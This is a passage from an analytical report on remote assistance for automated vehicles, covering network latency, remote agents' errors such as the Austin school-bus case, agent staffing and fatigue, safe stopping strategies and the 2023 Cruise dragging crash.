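
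Such a rule requires the system to measure delay continuously. Neumeier's measurements from moving cars in Germany showed that remote driving over mobile networks was possible in principle, but that the connection varied too much for remote driving to be reliable at all times.

### The companies' latency figures

The figures that the seven American companies gave the senator or his staff are less comparable than they look.

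| Company | Typical latency | Worst case | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad | None given | Medians, one way |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Usual range and worst case |
| Zoox | None given | 333 ms | Worst case only |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None given | Typical, one way |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | None given | Typical, separately by direction |
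| Aurora | None given | None given | |
| Tesla | None given | None given | |

Zoox's figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's, because Zoox's is a worst case and Waymo's is a median, which half of all transmissions exceed. May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its usual latency, and the same could be true of Waymo's. Rare delays matter in remote driving because video frames arrive so often. At 30 frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in a hundred occurs about every three seconds on average.

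The companies may also be measuring different parts of the loop. Waymo defines latency as the time to transmit information between agent and vehicle, while Nuro's letter gives a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds. In Modena, capturing, encoding and displaying the video took several times as long as sending it over the network. A company that measured only network delay would therefore report a much lower figure than one that measured from camera to screen, even with identical equipment.

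The senator's office and Waymo disagree about how much physical distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more, and points out that its American centres have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that Waymo's overseas latency is two thirds, or 100 milliseconds, higher than its American latency. The office is right that distance matters here. Light in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines, so distance probably explains at least half of the difference. However, the office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

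Tesla's missing figure is more serious, because Tesla is the only one of the seven that says its staff may take direct control.

### Direct control at low speed

Tesla's letter to the senator describes direct control as a last resort. A remote driver can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere the letter says that the car must be stationary. Once the remote driver has taken over, the software limits the speed to 10 mph. Before accepting commands, the car checks the connection and its own condition. Tesla intends this control to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for someone to reach it.

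The speed limit greatly reduces the effect of delay, but it has not prevented collisions. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* cites a count by the news site Electrek, which used Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration up to the agency's September 2026 data release.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
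| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a safety monitor was in the car in the first two cases, but this second person did not prevent the collisions either.

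Network delay probably didn't cause the slowest of these crashes. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A remote driver steering between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV may have misjudged the gap on a screen. At 9 mph, the car would move 1.2 metres in the same time, so delay could have contributed. The cause isn't clear from the reports, and a crash rate can't be calculated from the five collisions because Tesla does not disclose how often it uses direct control. The collisions do show that a remote driver can hit a stationary object even with limits on speed and connection quality.

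Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped partly in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. The agent does not make continuous steering corrections, so the unstable loop described above hardly arises. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

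These tools move a stuck car a short distance. Companies such as Vay and Elmo instead offer remote driving from a station with a steering wheel and pedals, which does not require an ADS in the car. A speed limit of 10 mph would make that service much less useful, and what happens when the connection fails matters more.

### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes a rule for handling a lost connection during remote driving. Suppose an automated car asks for a remote driver because it has reached roadworks outside its operational design domain. If the connection drops halfway through, the obvious backup is the ADS, which its engineers did not design to work in those roadworks.

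Braking in a straight line is a poor substitute. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car braking this way on an urban road with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that the strategy was unsafe under their assumptions. A driver assistance feature would not solve the problem either, because it needs a supervising driver, and the remote driver cannot supervise once the connection is lost.

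The proposal would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition without the connection, using an onboard system dedicated to that task. The permitted area could include roads on which the ADS cannot drive, provided the dedicated system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop there. If the vehicle approaches the edge of that area, it must hand control back to the ADS or stop while it still can.

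Giving the car a way to stop safely when it loses its connection is a better basis for safety than relying on a map of good mobile coverage. A vehicle maker cannot guarantee the connection, because it does not control the phone masts or how many people are using them. Coverage maps would still help a company choose routes with fewer interruptions.

The dedicated system would be hard to build because it must perceive the roadworks well enough to avoid workers and traffic, in a place that the ADS's designers excluded as too hard. Its task is narrower than the ADS's, though. A car that can't tell which lane the cones close might still see an empty stretch ahead where it could stop. The researchers illustrate their idea with an example rather than a road test, and they accept that it would prevent remote driving from being used in every place an ADS can't go.

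They also do not cover a connection that gets worse but still lets the remote driver control the car. A car with a perfect emergency stop could still weave at 50 km/h because of a 400-millisecond delay, so the rule would also need a speed limit that falls as the delay grows.

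## When the remote agent gives the wrong answer

Network delay does not explain the best-documented mistake by a remote agent. The car that asked the question was standing still, in daylight and clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, and labels the account preliminary and subject to change:

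1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.
2. A Waymo car with nobody inside, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth car passed the bus, using the lane next to the Waymo.
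6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus when Texas law required them to wait. There was no crash. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. That may be right, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the inquiry would likely take 12 to 14 months from January.

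Slow replies and overseas staff, two common worries about remote assistance, don't explain this mistake. The car could have waited until the bus left, so a slower reply might have prevented the violation. The agent was in the United States, and the question was about what the cameras showed, not about Texas law. The case shows that agents in the United States also make serious mistakes, though one case can't show that they and overseas agents are equally accurate.

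The onboard check did not stop the car either. A check that looks for objects in the path can pass an empty lane, and the lane beside a school bus may well be empty until a child runs out from in front of the bus. The law makes drivers wait because they might not see the child in time. Once the car was treating the signals as off, it had no basis for treating the empty lane as forbidden. It could still have braked for a child it detected, but without the extra protection that waiting provides.

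### The other Austin passings

Waymo cars had been passing Austin's school buses for months, and at least some of those cases had a different cause. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the road. The fault appeared with a software release on 20 August that changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

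That was a software planning error. The fix stops the car from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus, but it can't correct an agent who wrongly reports that the signals are off.

Agents may also have played a part in some of the earlier passings. Nearly six weeks before the January case, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also requested the criteria that the ADS or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed, and video of any session connected with a passing. Without that material, outsiders cannot tell which of the Austin cases were software errors and which were human errors.

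Waymo cars kept passing school buses illegally after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district has counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB adds one on 14 January. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the car. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the known cases come from Austin because its buses carry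 enforcement cameras.

Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and do better around them than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as people do. Settling the disagreement would require comparing violations per encounter for Waymo's cars and human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number of encounters.

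### Why an agent might answer "No"

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's reply or describe the agent's screen, workload or hours. Any company using remote agents has to deal with the possible causes below, whichever applied in Novi.

One possible cause is the wording of the question. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. The question also leaves out the stop arms, the other sign that traffic had to wait. An agent who looked only at the lamps and saw them dark could have honestly answered "No". It would be safer to have the agent tick what is visible: red lights flashing, stop arm out, children near the bus, none of these, can't tell. A leading question such as "Is it clear to pass?" would be worse, because it suggests the answer and makes the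 agent judge the manoeuvre as well as the scene.

The video may also mislead the agent. If a flashing lamp is dark half the time, an agent who glances at one frame has a 50 per cent chance of seeing it unlit, and five glances at random moments would all miss the light about 3 per cent of the time. The three cars in the lane between the bus and the Waymo could also have hidden the stop arms briefly. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, but this helps only if they take the time to do it. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", so the software, at least, probably had difficulty recognising the lights.

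Four other drivers had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, which might suggest that it wasn't loading. This is weak evidence in Austin, where the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles for passing its buses. The car and the agent also both had this evidence, so the agent's answer was less independent of the car's uncertainty than it might appear.

### Rare targets

People who look for something rare miss it more often than people who look for something common. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the agent's impression of the bus is a number that varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 0 when the signals are off and 3 when they are on. The agent answers "yes" whenever the number is above a cut-off c. If a share π of the buses in the agent's queue have active signals, the agent who makes the fewest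 mistakes overall uses

c = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − π)/π].

| Share of buses with active signals | Cut-off | Active signals missed | Inactive signals called active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the agent misses half of the active signals but is still right 99.4 per cent of the time. The agent's eyesight is the same in every row, but the amount of evidence the agent wants before reporting something unusual changes.

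The remedy in this model is to give missed signals more weight than unnecessary waits. If missing an active signal is treated as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, the best cut-off in the last row goes back to 1.5. The agent then misses 7 per cent of active signals, and the car waits unnecessarily for 7 per cent of buses with inactive signals.

Waymo has not disclosed whether "yes" was the rare answer in its queue. "Yes" would be common if the software mainly sends questions after it has already stopped for a loading bus, but active signals could be very rare if it sends one for every parked bus with a glint on its lamps. Waymo could check by counting its past questions.

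### Deference, hurry and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. It can lead a person to approve a wrong proposal, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. It does not explain the Austin reply well. The car had stopped and sent the agent an open question, so an agent who deferred to it would have been more likely to say that the signals were on. If anything, the car deferred to the agent, since it proceeded when told to.

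The bias matters more where agents approve a plan, as they do at Motional and May Mobility. If 98 of every 100 plans are sound, an agent who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time but adds no safety. To detect this, a company has to check how many of the bad plans its agents rejected.

Agents may also give wrong answers because they are rushed. Waymo and Motional both track how quickly their agents handle requests, and according to Waymo's letter to the senator, an interaction typically lasts only seconds. Both companies have good reason to avoid long waits, but a rushed agent is less able to rewind the video. Five more seconds make almost no difference to a car already waiting behind a school bus, so a company could leave handling time out of the agent's score for questions of this kind.

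Fatigue is harder to judge from outside. The agent in Michigan received the question at 8:55 a.m. local time. One of Waymo's example shifts runs from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., but that does not show when this agent started work or whether the agent was tired.

### What the companies do about mistakes

The letters describe a good deal of training and supervision.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | Review of agents' work |
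|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and others, away from the workstation | Reviews recorded sessions and investigates how errors arose |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Simulates mishandled cases for training and counsels the agent |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days running | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Audits random cases and takes agents off duty for coaching |
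| Waymo | Nine hours in its examples, including a night shift | Agents can log out when tired | Samples sessions, coaches monthly and decertifies after mistakes |
| Motional | Not stated | Not stated | Has supervisors on site and tracks completion and speed |
| Zoox | Not stated | Regular breaks and lunch | Tests and audits agents and supervises in real time |

Nuro describes a fatigue programme but gives no hours.

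Aurora's shifts are unusually long. Interiano attributes them to the need to support trucks around the clock, and adds that agents receive fatigue training and can report tiredness without being punished. The rotation averages an ordinary 42 hours a week, but fatigue in the twelfth hour of a night shift makes it harder to identify an odd shape on a freeway. May Mobility limits continuous work to 75 minutes, asks agents before each shift whether they are rested and sober, and has managers assess them as well. Such a schedule is much easier to keep with a daytime service and a small team, as May Mobility has.

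May Mobility's arrangement appears to protect better against tired agents, though accuracy doesn't depend on hours alone, because an agent may be bored by a quiet queue or worn out by a busy one. Aurora links every session to the agent who handled it, and the other companies keep similar logs, so all of them could plot wrong answers against hours since the start of the shift. None of the letters includes such a plot.

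Certification may not show how often agents will miss active signals at work. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and retests agents every six months. If its system of certificates worked as described, the agent in Novi was certified to answer this question. Part of the testing uses recordings of real events. But if half of the buses in a test have active signals, an agent who missed 7 per cent of those signals could, in the model above, miss 51 per cent at work, where active signals are rarer.

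Random audits also sample too few answers to rare questions. Suppose a fleet receives 40,000 answers a week, 100 of them about school bus signals, and auditors check 2 per cent of them at random. They see about two school bus answers a week. If auditors find no mistakes in n answers, they can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 per cent therefore takes 300 answers without a mistake, or almost three years of random audits. If auditors checked all 100 school bus answers each week, it would take three weeks. Companies should choose which answers to audit by how much harm a mistake could do, starting with every answer that lets a car pass a school bus.

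They could also put recorded scenes with known answers into the queue at quiet moments. This would measure agents' accuracy on the job and require them to give the rare answer more often. The vehicles would lose no time if the software withdrew the recording whenever a real request came in.

Waymo decertifies agents immediately after a mistake, until they complete remedial training. This takes careless agents off the queue quickly, but it might also discourage agents from reporting their own mistakes. A wrong "No" that causes no crash can easily go unnoticed, and in Austin the cameras were on the bus. Aurora promises not to retaliate against agents who report fatigue, and gives them a separate channel for other safety concerns. A similar promise to agents who report a wrong answer would probably bring in more information than punishment does.

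The senator asked all seven companies about any crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported no such crash or near-miss. Waymo withheld its response as confidential business information on 17 February 2026, five weeks after the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin, and the NTSB published the case two weeks later. Waymo may not have regarded passing without a crash as a near-miss. But the public learned of the agent's error from an investigator, and would have no other way of learning about most such errors.

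### A second agent, an "unsure" reply and waiting

In Austin, the remote agent's wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting unnecessarily. It makes sense to require more evidence for the reply that lets the car proceed.

The table compares some ways of doing that for an agent who takes 10 seconds and wrongly answers "No" for 5 per cent of buses with active signals. All the figures are illustrative.

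| Rule | Wrongly released, per 1,000 buses with active signals | Delay added |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's "No" releases the car | 50 | None |
| A second agent must confirm each "No" | 2.5 to 17 | About 10 seconds, after a "No" only |
| The agent may answer "unsure", and the car then waits | 20, if three in five mistaken agents would have chosen it | None after a firm answer, otherwise until the scene becomes clear |
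| The car waits until its own cameras also show the signals off for 10 seconds | Only the cases that agent and car both get wrong | At least 10 seconds, and the rest of the stop if the bus is loading |

The range in the second row depends on how far the two agents make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability e and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, both are wrong with probability

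e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e at 5 per cent and no correlation, this is 0.25 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 1.7 per cent, so the second agent cuts the wrong releases to a third instead of a twentieth. Two people who look at the same dark frame and read the same ambiguous question will often agree for the same bad reason. The second agent should at least not see the first one's answer, and would do better with a replay from a few seconds earlier or a differently worded question. There is a cost in needless waiting as well, because the second agent will sometimes overrule a correct "No". (The extra work also affects how many agents a fleet needs.)

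An "unsure" reply is easy to add, but none of the letters describes one, even though several companies have supervisors on hand to help. It works only if agents use it, and they will learn to guess instead if a company scores "unsure" as a failure to resolve the request.

Waiting by default gives the strongest protection against a single wrong answer. Much of the delay it adds is legally required anyway, because a car must wait for a loading bus. But the car could wait indefinitely if the bus has broken down or if the car can't read its lamps at all. Consulting a second agent after a time limit would deal with most of these cases.

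Koopman suggests reducing the need to ask remote agents by using online tracking apps to steer cars away from buses, or by putting safety drivers in the cars. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were collecting and dropping off students, and Waymo refused. Waymo would have lost some trips each school day during a temporary halt, but the halt would have prevented both the software errors and the agents' wrong answers while the company worked on them.

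Waiting also has to be safe where the car is. In Austin, the Waymo was stopped in a through lane on a street with a 35 mph limit, and at least one driver had already driven around it.

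## Stopping safely while waiting for help

A vehicle that asks for remote assistance may get an answer in ten seconds, in ten minutes or not at all. While it waits, it has to keep its passengers and everyone around it safe with its own equipment, usually by stopping. It can choose from several minimal risk manoeuvres, the engineering term for moves that end in a minimal risk condition.

### Ways to wait

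| Option | What the vehicle needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | Reliable perception over at least its stopping distance, and a path it may use | A slow vehicle is itself a hazard on a fast road |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Following drivers have to notice it |
| Pull over | A map or clear view of a permitted space, room to fit, and a view of traffic beside and behind | It may cross someone's path, or find no space |
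| Leave the motorway | Nearly full driving ability as far as the next exit | It drives for minutes with whatever fault caused the problem |

A vehicle that continues slowly must be able to stop within the distance it can see reliably. If fog cuts that distance to 10 metres, and the vehicle reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it can drive at up to 32 km/h. That speed is reasonable in a town but dangerous on a motorway, where lorries may approach from behind at 80 km/h.

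Stopping in lane is the easiest option for the software. Braking gently gives following drivers more time to react, but stopping from 120 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 17 seconds and 278 metres, and the lane has to be clear for that distance. Leaving the motorway is the hardest option because the software has to keep driving until it reaches an exit. If the next exit is 3 kilometres away, a truck at 80 km/h needs two and a quarter minutes to get there.

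A fault can also prevent a car from reaching a safer place to stop. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise (2024), gave a Californian regulator an investigation report that includes the company's ranking of faults. The car kept driving with minor faults and pulled over at the side of the road with more serious ones. If it had partly lost its main driving system, it slowed gradually and steered out of high-risk areas such as intersections. If it had lost that system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. This order is sensible, but the most badly damaged cars stop in their lane, which is the worst of these places to stop.

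### When contact is lost

Companies say that a lost connection or an unanswered request leads to a safe stop. Aurora told the senator that its truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and Motional's vehicle stays where it is if the agent can't help. Stopping safely is the right design rule, and it looks easy to follow in remote assistance because the ADS drives throughout and loses only advice.

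*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* identifies a gap in this reasoning that also affects remote driving. If an agent guides the vehicle into roadworks outside its operational design domain and the connection drops, the ADS is still driving, but in conditions it was not designed to drive or stop in. Rain that starts during the session could have the same effect. The proposed limit on where remote operation is allowed therefore covers remote advice too.

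The same work cites a British specification for remotely operated vehicles, BSI Flex 1886, which requires the vehicle to be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself when the link fails. It also warns that simply braking straight ahead will often be risky. Other researchers have proposed that a remotely driven vehicle always keep a free corridor ahead that is long enough to brake in. This protects whatever is in front of the vehicle but not the driver behind it.

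An automated vehicle should sometimes keep driving after it loses contact. For example, a robotaxi that is driving normally when it loses its signal in a tunnel should usually continue to the exit. If it stopped as soon as the link failed, it would tend to stop where coverage is poor, which includes some of the worst places to stop.

### Places where a stop is dangerous

The danger of stopping in a live lane comes from drivers who do not expect a stationary car. A tunnel makes this worse if it has no shoulder and a bend hides the car. Smoke from a crash or fire also has few ways out of a tunnel.

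Suppose the warning lights at a rail crossing start flashing 25 seconds before a train arrives. A car stopped on the rails is in no danger until then, but afterwards it has only 25 seconds to get an answer and move. Remote assistance might sometimes manage that, but nobody should rely on it. The car should not enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side, and any minimal risk manoeuvre that begins on the rails should move the car off them before it stops. Cruise's ranking allowed for steering out of high-risk areas, but, as described, a car in the ranking's worst state would have stopped where it was.

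A stopped robotaxi that is in no danger itself can still endanger a patient by blocking an ambulance. The patient may be several streets away, where neither the car's sensors nor a remote agent can see them. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. Emergency workers had to steer the car out of the way.

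Their paper compiles 11 such entries from news reports, city documents and a legislative hearing, and assigns each to a failure of perception, planning or control. The others include:

- about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's narrow North Beach streets and could not clear the road (the city saw something similar on a larger scale in its December 2025 blackout);
- robotaxis that pulled over in severe weather in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp;
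- repeated unplanned stops in San Francisco that held up buses and streetcars;
- a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine.

The collection shows that these things happen, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues do not explain how they selected the incidents, and five of the 11 come from the one hearing. They call the list a small sample and not comprehensive, but also say it is meant to be representative. The list does not include a count of stops that caused no trouble, and it has almost no information on how long the stops lasted. It is also unclear how they could assign causes without the vehicles' data.

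Several of the entries involve problems other than stopping. In one, robotaxis drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and in another, a robotaxi drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. Those vehicles should have stopped or stayed where they were, so making vehicles less likely to stop would not have helped.

Tandon and colleagues propose that vehicles learn to follow instructions from people at the scene. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, far less than a remote agent would need. The system was tested under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and a firefighter waving in smoke would be harder to interpret. The vehicle also has to determine whether the person waving has any authority, so the researchers want it to estimate its confidence in both the gesture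 and the person making it. They also suggest spoken commands, live data on roadworks, and better remote guidance.

Gestures and speech would help most when the car works properly but can't interpret the scene, as may have happened with the Austin ambulance. They would do little for a car that has stopped because its cameras or computers failed, and emergency workers would still need a quick way to move it by hand.

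### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The table combines Exponent's findings with those of *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs when remote staff became involved.

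| Seconds after impact | Car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | The pedestrian lands in its lane, about 21 feet ahead | Not connected |
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact | Not connected |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her | Not connected |
| 1.8 | Stops, and starts to pull over about 0.05 seconds later | Not connected |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion | Connecting or about to connect |
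| 5 | Is still pulling over | Connected by now to slightly delayed video and sound |
| 5.8 | Detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop | Connected |
| 8.8 | Comes to rest | Connected |

The software's response to a collision depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how hard it was. The software determined the location from the object's tracked position just before impact. But the pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from the LiDAR sensors, which detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas for a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop.

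The car was already in the outermost lane. It moved anyway because its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not treat the location as a valid place to stop. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor rather than a leading cause.

Better object recognition alone would not have solved this problem. The software had stopped tracking the pedestrian as a person 0.3 seconds before impact, but it was designed to treat any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian once a collision had occurred. Exponent therefore concluded that the lapse in recognition did not contribute to the car's response. The system did, however, have her location wrong.

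The decision to pull over was therefore an error that the system did not flag. The minimal risk manoeuvre relied on the same sensors and tracking that had just failed, and it injured the pedestrian further. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

The car stopped because its wheel speeds did not match, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Without this, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Although the software misinterpreted the mismatch, wheel speed was useful evidence because it did not depend on what the cameras and LiDAR had detected. As Koopman points out, the fault triggered a gradual stop rather than an immediate one. The car took another three seconds to come to rest, whereas hard braking from 7.7 mph, its top speed during the pullover, takes about half a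 second.

Remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. The car had started moving before they connected, and if they connected at five seconds, less than four seconds of movement remained. In that time an agent would have had to watch delayed video, realise that someone was under the car and send a command to stop. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one agent saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. These accounts are second-hand, and the investigators did not manage to interview either agent.

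If the car had stayed where it first stopped, the same agents would have had as much time as they needed. Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it has established where every pedestrian is, including any underneath it. Waiting would have done little harm here, at night on a street with a 25 mph limit. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. If so, an attempt to fix the kind of problem described in *When Stopping Fails* contributed to a much worse one. Tandon and colleagues include the crash in their collection but blame the sudden stop, although the dragging happened because the car moved again.

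Remote staff could also have called an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. A bystander's call reached the emergency services about two minutes after the crash. Six minutes later, responders used the car's communication link to ask the remote centre to keep the car still, and the centre did so.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicle systems and states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", which was accurate for a company that had driven about 5 million miles. At the same rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's today, which drives over 4 million miles a week, would have such a collision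 every two and a half to 25 weeks.

### How long a stop can last

The risk of a stop depends on where the vehicle stands and for how long. A rough estimate is the number of vehicles that approach during the stop multiplied by the chance that any one of them hits the stopped vehicle. In an invented example, 60 vehicles an hour pass a car stopped on a side street and one in a million hits it, while 1,200 an hour pass a car stopped in a motorway lane and one in 20,000 hits it.

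| Length of stop | Chance of a collision, side street | Chance of a collision, motorway lane |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| 2 minutes | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |

On these figures, stopping for ten seconds in the motorway lane is riskier than stopping for 20 minutes in the side street. A collision on the motorway would also be worse, since a car at 120 km/h has 16 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h.

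In reality the risk doesn't grow evenly. The first driver behind has the least warning. Later drivers may see hazard lights or a queue, but the end of the queue is a new hazard. The model doesn't apply when the vehicle stops on a rail crossing or blocks an ambulance, because the harm then depends on a train or a patient rather than on passing traffic.

The model does help with the choice between staying and moving. Let r be the chance of a collision per second where the vehicle stands, r′ the chance per second in the safer place, and m the chance that the move itself causes an equally bad collision. For a wait of T seconds, moving is the better choice if

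m < (r − r′)T, or equivalently T > m/(r − r′).

Suppose the safer place is ten times as safe and moving there carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. On the motorway, moving is worthwhile for any wait longer than about 7 seconds, so the vehicle should pull over before anyone responds. In the side street, moving is worthwhile only if the wait will exceed 1 hour and 51 minutes.

m is much larger after the car has hit a pedestrian. If moving has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone under the car, staying put is better for waits of up to 11 minutes, even in the motorway lane. The Cruise car was on a far slower road, and its software waited a twentieth of a second before moving.

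To use this rule, the vehicle needs an estimate of T before the answer arrives. It cannot predict how long an agent will need to assess the scene, but the remote centre can send it the number of other vehicles waiting. If the queue is long, a vehicle that would otherwise have paused in its lane should look for a better place to stop while it still can.

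## How many remote agents a fleet needs

A vehicle's wait for an answer depends on how many agents are on duty and how much work the fleet sends them. Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Waymo said how many agents it had. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

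### What the ratio leaves out

The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including cars charging at a depot. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo does not publish how many are in service, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a moving robotaxi averages 12 mph (an assumption), about 2,000 are moving at a typical moment, or 28 for each agent. There will be more on a Saturday evening and fewer at four in the morning.

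The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, the police and towing. A single crash might occupy one member for an hour. The 70 are also only the agents on duty, and keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people at 40 hours each, not allowing for holidays.

Even exact counts of agents and cars would not show how much help the cars need. Seventy people can't steer 2,000 moving cars, so a commentary on Human Progress is right that the ratio proves robotaxis are not remote-controlled. The commentary also takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, which it isn't. If each question took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The ratio is consistent with any rate up to that, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey could not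 get the actual rate from any company.

According to the same commentary, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. The figure is second-hand. A required ratio reflects how cautious the regulator is, and worry about taxi drivers' jobs also played a part in this one, according to the commentary. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars need a fourteenth as much help as Chinese ones. If each vehicle needed 30 seconds of help an hour, an agent with three vehicles would be busy for 90 seconds an hour.

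Other American operators' ratios are unknown. Interiano names two centres for Aurora, Tesla's letter names two and Motional's names one, but none gives staff numbers. May Mobility says it employs "a relatively small number" of agents. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, although 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents work out to about 43 vehicles per agent. It plans staffing by city and hour, so its working ratios presumably vary too.

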